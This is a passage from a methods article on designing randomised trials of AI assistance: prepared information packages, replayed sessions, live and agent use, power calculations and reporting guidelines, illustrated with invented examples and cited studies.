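Training people and giving them the live system is a more direct way to approach the ceiling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying participants' training and the tools built around the model. Some evidence suggests that skill matters. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI access among 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. Access raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, and effects were generally larger for apprentices with above-average AI literacy. The trial did not randomise AI literacy, so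 other differences between the apprentices could explain the larger effects.

In the Active Site trial, by contrast, previous experience with AI made no clear difference to the benefit, and people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate role for skill. Four hours of general training may also be too little to show what skilled use looks like, but nobody can give participants several years of practice in a few weeks. An expert package can't replace the trained group, but it's still a useful addition because it shows what happens when the information is already good.

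The gap between the present-user effect and the ceiling may also shrink as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes of mid-2025 models and handled poorly written prompts much better. If a vague question gets almost the same answer as an expert's question, novices need less skill to approach the ceiling. The laboratory results from 2025 probably understate what novices could do with today's models.

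### When the assistant does the work

Simulating an AI with prepared information makes sense if people do the task themselves and the AI tells them something useful. But many current systems are agents, which carry out a series of steps and return finished work. If an agent writes and tests a program, participants given only the facts it used would still have to do the programming. Those facts would be almost useless to someone who can't program, even though the agent would help them a great deal.

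The largest gain in the study by Zhang and colleagues was on a coding task, where novices scored 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it. The participants all had some programming experience, but a model can write most of a program for its user, so reading about the same biology would probably not have produced this gain.

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues offer clearer evidence in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* that AI can improve people's work without teaching them to do it themselves. They gave 573 consultants data science tasks outside their skills, and randomly chose some to receive ChatGPT and training in how to use it. Those consultants scored higher than the others on all three tasks, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions on their own. A study that gave people ChatGPT's explanations and tested what they had learned could have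 missed the main benefit, which was better work while using ChatGPT.

The consultants worked with a chatbot on tasks that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone, so the study didn't test an agent that does the whole job. It still shows a risk of replacing a live chatbot with prepared material. If researchers had saved ChatGPT's own attempts and presented them as finished work, they would have left out whatever the consultants did to make the work succeed.

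To represent an agent, the substitute would have to be a finished product together with the job of checking it. Researchers could save the agent's program or analysis and let participants accept it, repair it or start again. Let g be the share of products that are right, k the chance that a person keeps a right one intact, and r the chance that a person repairs a wrong one. Then:

Share of final products that are right = g × k + (1 − g) × r

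In an invented example, one person checks lightly, keeping 98% of the right products and repairing 10% of the wrong ones. Another checks thoroughly and makes more changes, so they keep only 95% of the right products but repair half of the wrong ones.

| Agent's own success rate | Final success, light checking | Final success, thorough checking |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 94% | 93% |

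A thorough checker raises the final success rate by 6 percentage points when the agent is right 80% of the time. With the better agent, the same checker lowers the success rate, because it spoils nearly 5% of all products and repairs only 2.5%. Novices can rarely repair an expert product, so they will mostly pass on whatever the agent made. For digital misuse by novices, the model-alone score may therefore predict the outcome better than any study of how people read, but only if the novices can tell the agent what they want.

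A saved product leaves out that instruction. The agent's work depends on what the user asked for, just as a chatbot's answer depends on the question, so researchers again have to decide whose request to use. They could collect instructions from ordinary users, run the agent on each one and give the products to other people. But those people would not know exactly what the first user wanted, which could make errors harder to find. They also could not stop the agent halfway or approve its next step. And people may check work less carefully when they requested it themselves, much as Zheng and colleagues' participants accepted more faulty answers after an assistant had asked about their preferences.

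The product also may not show everything the agent did. An agent can change files or send messages while producing a correct result, and someone who sees only the result can't catch this. If users of the real system can read a record of its actions, participants should get the same record. The researchers should also measure how long people spend checking, because an agent that raises quality may save little time if every product needs a long inspection.

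Laboratory work combines both difficulties. An agent could plan an experiment and interpret its results while a person does the practical steps. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench tests agents on 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw experimental data, though without a person at the bench. Researchers could give participants a saved copy of the agent's plan, but participants would need a live agent once their own results began to differ from it, because researchers couldn't prepare an interpretation of those results in advance.

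## Study designs that separate information from interaction

None of the experiments described so far compared all four of ordinary search, an information package, a replayed session and a live assistant in one randomized trial. Such a trial could show how much of the gap between prepared information and live use comes from what the AI wrote, and how much from taking part in the conversation. Some of the comparisons need relatively few participants and others need thousands, so researchers have to choose which ones to run.

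### Five arms and a score

Suppose each participant answers one of 20 written health questions. As in the invented trial used earlier, 40% of the control arm answer correctly, compared with 70% of the fixed-information arm, 58% of the replay arm and 55% of the live arm. A fifth arm takes a short course on using AI before getting the live assistant, and 62% answer correctly. The researchers also give the model the 20 questions directly, and it gets 18 right, for a model-alone score of 90%.

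| Comparison | Points | What it estimates | What it still mixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-information − control | +30 | Reading this package instead of searching | Facts, AI label, reading time |
| Replay − control | +18 | Reading a stranger's session instead of searching | The same, plus the stranger's questions |
| Live − control | +15 | Access for people with their present skills | Asking, the AI's answers, conversation, expectations |
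| Trained live − control | +22 | The course and access together | AI help and anything the course taught about health |
| Fixed-information − replay | +12 | How much more useful the package is to read | Facts, errors, length, layout |
| Live − replay | −3 | Having a conversation instead of reading one | Effort, time, how well people's own sessions suit them |
| Live − fixed-information | −15 | The error from using the package to stand for live use | Content, interaction, fit |
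| Trained live − live | +7 | The course, for people who have access | Better questions, better judgement of answers, health facts |
| Trained live − fixed-information | −8 | How far trained users fall short of the package | Content, interaction, fit, the course |
| Trained live − replay | +4 | Little on its own | The course, different content, interaction, fit |

A second replay arm would show how the course worked. Its members would read trained users' sessions without taking the course. If 66% of them answered correctly, compared with 58% of those who read untrained users' sessions, the course must have improved what users got from the assistant, because the readers in both groups had the same skills.

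The trained arm has to run alongside an untrained one. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), people who had used ChatGPT at most once or twice did an educational activity with it three times, learned a set of prompting guidelines, and then did the same activity three more times. Any improvement after the training could come from the guidelines or from practice. An untrained live arm gets the same practice, so comparing the two arms removes the effect of practice.

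The model-alone score is a useful reference point, but subtracting it from an arm's score doesn't give a causal effect, because the model-alone score involves no participants. If the package consists of the model's 20 answers, the drop from 90% to 70% means that participants rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, by 20 percentage points. If an expert has edited the answers, the comparison should use the package's accuracy instead of the model's.

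### Keeping the arms alike

Each difference in the table has the stated meaning only if the researchers keep everything else the same. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) shows how hard this is. Participants judged AI answers to nine questions, some of which contained made-up statements. A control group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw three search results picked by the researchers. A third group instead had a search bar with the query already typed, which they could use to open and explore a real results page.

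Typing the query for people was a good choice because it removed differences in wording. The comparison between fixed and live search still mixes several differences. People with live search could open more pages, and only they had to upload a screenshot of the results.

Instructions can differ between arms too. Costello and colleagues gave participants who read a single AI message the same instructions as those who had a full discussion, except for the first two sentences. Their control group talked with the AI about the American medical system, firefighters or pets, which kept the experience of chatting with an AI and removed only the relevant content. This is a good control for studying persuasion, but not for measuring an assistant's practical benefit.

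In a UK classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), students who got a fixed hint answered the first question of the next unit correctly 56.2% of the time, compared with 66.2% for students who talked with a human-supervised AI tutor. The 10-point difference could come from better explanations, more time on the problem or the conversation itself. A replay arm, in which some students read another student's tutoring session on the same unit, could have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of being tutored.

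### Running a replay arm

1. Randomly assign everyone when they enrol, then let the live arm work first. Readers have to wait for recorded sessions, but recruiting them later could bring in a different kind of person.
2. Record every live session on one fixed version of the model. Get users' consent for strangers to read their sessions, and remove personal details.
3. Keep the sessions of people who gave up or asked nothing. A reader who draws an empty session works without help, just as its owner did. Leaving these sessions out would make the average session look more useful than it was.
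4. Draw a session at random for each reader from the people who had the same question. Use every session once before using any of them twice.
5. Show the whole conversation in order, including the user's messages, with the same layout and AI label as in the live arm.
6. Match the time that readers and live users spend.
7. Compare the average scores, allowing for any sessions that several people read.

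Readers and live users should spend the same amount of time on a topic, but reading a conversation is much quicker than having one. If live users spend nine minutes and readers spend two, the live users get seven extra minutes to think. One solution is to show readers each message at the moment it appeared in the original session. *Word learning from a tablet app* describes a similar arrangement for toddlers. Some chose which objects to hear named, and each of the others heard the names chosen by a child of the same age, in the same order and for the same length of time.

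Adults may stop paying attention while they wait for a stranger to type. Researchers could instead give both arms the same total time for reading and answering, and let people divide it as they like. They could also have readers do something with the text. In *Support for learning under naturalistic conditions*, people reread and retyped the exact phrases that a randomly matched participant had written from memory after visiting a virtual exhibit. Retyping prevents skimming, but it also makes people read more carefully than they would read an ordinary chatbot answer.

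People who read the same session tend to get similar results, because they all saw the same good or bad advice. Four readers of one session therefore provide less information than four readers of different ones. If k people read each session and their scores have a correlation of r, then:

Effective number of readers = actual number ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With 160 readers, four per session and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of readers is 160 ÷ 1.3, or about 123. Researchers can allow for this by calculating standard errors that treat each session as a cluster. Otherwise, the result will look more certain than it is.

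Using each session only once also pairs each reader with one original user. Both people's scores depend on what the session contained, so comparing them within the pair cancels some of the chance variation. The more strongly the paired scores correlate, the fewer people the trial needs.

### What earlier replays have found

Psychologists have used yoked designs for decades to test whether people learn more by doing something than by watching it. The closest precedent is *Constructing Knowledge from Dialog in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Craig, Driscoll and Gholson, 2004), in which some college students talked with a computer tutor called AutoTutor and others watched recorded sessions. From pretest to posttest, students who talked with the tutor improved by 1.86 standard deviations and those who watched improved by 1.12.

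Conversation seems to have helped a great deal here, but the result is uncertain. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) points out that two later experiments by Craig's group found equal gains for participants and observers. In one of the 2004 experiments, the advantage of taking part fell from 0.71 to 0.38 standard deviations when the observers worked together. Chi's *Why students learn more from dialogue* reports that pairs of students who watched recorded tutoring could learn as much as the students in the recordings. If live users work alone, replay readers should too, because a partner gives them a conversation of their own.

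VanLehn and colleagues ran seven experiments in which a tutor and a text covered the same physics. When the material suited the students, those who talked with a tutor did not learn reliably more than those who read. Dialogue had a reliable advantage, and a large one, only when students who had never taken college physics studied material written for students who had.

Their review of older studies also found that tutoring usually beat reading or watching alone, but usually didn't beat reading combined with solving problems or answering questions. In a trial of AI assistance, the replay readers have a task to do, so they are more like the people who combined reading with problems or questions. This is a reason to expect a small difference between live and replay arms when the text is at the right level, and a larger one when novices read an expert's session. The comparison is only suggestive,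 though, because learning physics is not the same as answering a question with help at hand.

Even the direction of the effect varies. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis had some people choose which examples to see while learning to sort objects into categories, and showed others the same examples in the same order. Which group did better depended on the structure of the problem. The toddlers with the tablet app learned words better when another child had made the choices.

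A replay can also test a specific explanation for people's mistakes. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, people who made repeated choices gave too much weight to immediate feedback and too little to delayed feedback. They might have done this because immediate feedback felt more like a result of their own choice. To test this, the researchers had 57 people watch 63 choices by an earlier participant, with the same feedback and timing, and then make 42 choices themselves. Immediate feedback still influenced their choices much more than delayed feedback (weights of 2.62 and 1.48), so people can develop the bias without making the original choices. Similarly, if people who read a replayed conversation make the same mistakes as live users, having the conversation probably didn't cause those mistakes.

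### How many people each comparison needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it is real, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. For two arms of equal size with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is:

People per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Together they give 2.80² ≈ 7.85. For the live and fixed-information arms, at 55% and 70%:

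7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2100) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 160 people per arm

For the live and replay arms, at 55% and 58%:

7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,300 people per arm

The terms in brackets hardly change, but the difference is a fifth as large. Because the difference is squared, the trial needs about 25 times as many people. The table also shows the numbers for a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects.

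| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm at 5% | People per arm at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live and fixed-information | 55% and 70% | 160 | 270 |
| Replay and fixed-information | 58% and 70% | 250 | 420 |
| Live and trained live | 55% and 62% | 770 | 1,300 |
| Live and replay | 55% and 58% | 4,300 | 7,300 |

Differences in content often take fewer participants to detect because they can be very large. A researcher can put the decisive fact in every package, while perhaps half of live users never obtain it. When everyone reads the same words, the conditions differ only in effort, time and fit, which may help some people and hinder others. The average effect of conversation may therefore be small, but it could also be large. If it were as large as the 0.71 standard deviations that Craig and colleagues found, about 30 people per arm would be enough to detect it.

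A replay arm can be worth including even when researchers can't recruit 4,300 people. With 250 people per arm, they could still detect the content difference. The 95% interval for the live score minus the replay score would extend about 9 points either side of the estimate, which would rule out a very large benefit from conversation. To show that live and replay scores are within 5 points of each other, they would need about 1,700 people per arm, even if the true scores were identical.

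Most trials are far too small for this. The median trial in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two arms of 55, would have 80% power only to detect a difference of at least about 27 points if success rates were near 50%. In the UK classroom trial, students with the AI tutor scored 5.5 points higher than students with an unassisted human tutor. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −1.5 to 12.5 points, so the tutors could be equally good.

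Giving each person several questions reduces the number of participants needed. If each person answers ten questions, and their results on any two have a correlation of 0.2, those ten answers provide about as much information as 3.6 answers from different people. The comparison between live and replay then needs about 1,200 people per arm instead of 4,300.

Researchers can recruit fewer people by having each person try both conditions, but the order can then affect the results. In *ReLay*, everyone read fixed summaries before using interactive ones, because skills learned in the conversations might have carried over to later reading. Results improved suddenly at the switch, which fits an effect of the new format better than gradual learning. But because nobody used the formats in the opposite order, practice and fatigue remain possible explanations. Randomising the order would balance both,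 although people who chatted first could still carry skills over to the fixed summaries.

### A live arm on some of the tasks

Live sessions can be expensive, especially when tasks are long or someone has to supervise. A cheaper design runs the control and fixed-information arms on every task and the live arm on only some of them. The researchers measure the gap between live use and the package on those tasks and apply it to the rest:

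Estimated live effect on all tasks = package effect on all tasks + average gap on the live tasks

Suppose the trial has 40 tasks and the prepared information raises accuracy by 30 points across all 40. On ten tasks, participants using a live system score 15 points lower than those given the prepared information, so the estimated effect of the live system is 30 − 15 = 15 points.

This calculation assumes that the average gap on the other 30 tasks is the same as on these ten. If the researchers picked the ten at random, the assumption is right on average, but chance in which tasks they picked can still shift the estimate a lot. If the gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% interval for the live effect runs from about 8 to 22, however many people take part. With 20 live tasks, it narrows to about 11 to 19. Money may therefore be better spent on more live tasks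 than on more people for each task.

Choosing the live tasks by hand is riskier, because a gap measured on questions that people can paste in, as in the flight manual study, could be badly wrong for tasks in which they have to describe symptoms, as in the medical trial. Researchers who know which tasks require users to describe a problem can group the tasks accordingly and randomly select some from each group to run live.

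Researchers sometimes want to leave out the tasks that are hardest to run live, such as long or hazardous ones. Random sampling then can't justify assuming that the gap is the same on those tasks. The gap probably differs, because people have more chances to get stuck on a long task. The researchers can at least report how large the gap would have to be to change their conclusion. In the example, live access would still help unless live users scored more than 30 points below users given the package.

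### What practitioners worry about

For a RAND project, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 about problems in running live trials. Of the 16 trials they discussed, 15 were randomised, six concerned biology, and three will probably never be made public because of security or commercial secrecy. Most interviewees were American, and only one worked at an AI company, although the researchers had approached more people from AI companies.

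The interviews yielded a list of nine threats to a trial's validity and nine groups of remedies. The last column of the table gives an assessment of how each threat changes when researchers replace the live system with a fixed package.

| Threat | Remedies from the interviews | With a fixed package |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks may not resemble the real problem | Shared task libraries, advice from experts | Remains |
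| The right comparison is unclear | Agreed conventions for control arms | Remains |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Studying staggered product launches | Remains |
| Skill with AI varies and changes | Measure it, train people, balance the arms | Mostly gone for asking, remains for judging answers |
| The model changes during the trial | Access to frozen versions | Gone |
| Help leaks between arms | Monitoring, separate schedules, restricted laptops | Remains, and may get worse |
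| Expectations affect results | Graders who don't know the arm | Easier to control |
| Secrecy limits what researchers can report | Full details for approved readers only | Remains for dangerous content |
| Results may not apply to later models | Better records, combining several studies | Worse |

Paskov and colleagues also rated how specific each threat is to language models, and only changes to the model got their highest rating. One interviewee described a model that had begun to refuse requests it used to accept, although its name hadn't changed. Using saved text avoids this problem, but participants will still differ in how well they judge answers, so the trial should measure their AI experience beforehand.

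Leaks between arms could become more serious. People with the package, like those in the control arm, can secretly open a chatbot and get live help. A short text is also easy to forward to a friend in another arm. Besides monitoring, interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Good pay for correct answers makes the task more realistic but also gives the control arm a reason to cheat.

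The results of any trial are hard to apply to later models. One interviewee noted that when a reviewer asks about a different model, researchers can't rerun the study as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit new people. A prepared information package makes this harder because the result depends on one set of prompts and one person's choices as well as on one model.

### What a fixed-information study should report

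*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, on topics from sample size to conflicts of interest. They are written for trials in which participants have access to AI, so some need adapting for a study in which no participant does. For example, the advice to record model versions and share prompts has to cover the researchers' own sessions with the model. The entries below, for the invented health trial, give the minimum readers need to judge what the package represents.

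| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who prompted | One researcher with two years of daily AI use and no medical training |
| Model and date | Exact version and settings, 3–5 March 2026, web search on |
| Prompts | Full text of all prompts, including failed attempts |
| Selection rule | First complete answer to each question, with no editing |
| Accuracy | 18 of 20 answers right, with the two wrong ones identified |
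| Display | 150–250 words above the question, visible until the participant answered |
| Label | "Answer from an AI assistant" |
| Timing | Text appeared before participants gave any answer, with no minimum reading time |

The selection rule is among the most important items and the easiest to leave out. Researchers should write it down before they see any output. When they report accuracy, they should also report participants' results separately for right and wrong answers.

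Researchers should still measure people's knowledge and AI experience before assigning them to arms, and choose one main outcome in advance. Participants in the control arm should see a similar screen without the AI text. The main analysis should include everyone assigned to receive the prepared information, even those who never read it, because dropping them would undo the random assignment. A second analysis can estimate the effect on people who did read it.

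The framework draws on long experience in medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether following it improves AI trials. Some of its numbers are rules of thumb, such as the estimate that testing an interaction takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect. The earlier example with facts and AI labels needed 49 times as many.

With 160 people in each arm, the researchers in the invented trial could write:

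> Adults recruited online each answered one of 20 written health questions in a single session. Some read an AI-labelled answer that a researcher had obtained from the model in March 2026, and others used ordinary internet search. Reading the AI answer raised the share of correct responses by 30 percentage points (95% interval 20 to 40) compared with searching. Eighteen of the 20 AI answers were right. We did not test how well participants would have done using the model themselves.

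If the trial also had live and replay arms of the same size, the last sentence would change:

Participants who used the model themselves scored 15 points higher than the search group (interval 4 to 26) and 15 points lower than those who read the prepared answers (5 to 25). They scored 3 points lower than people who read other users' sessions, but the interval runs from 14 points lower to 8 points higher, so we can't say whether having the conversation themselves helped or hurt.
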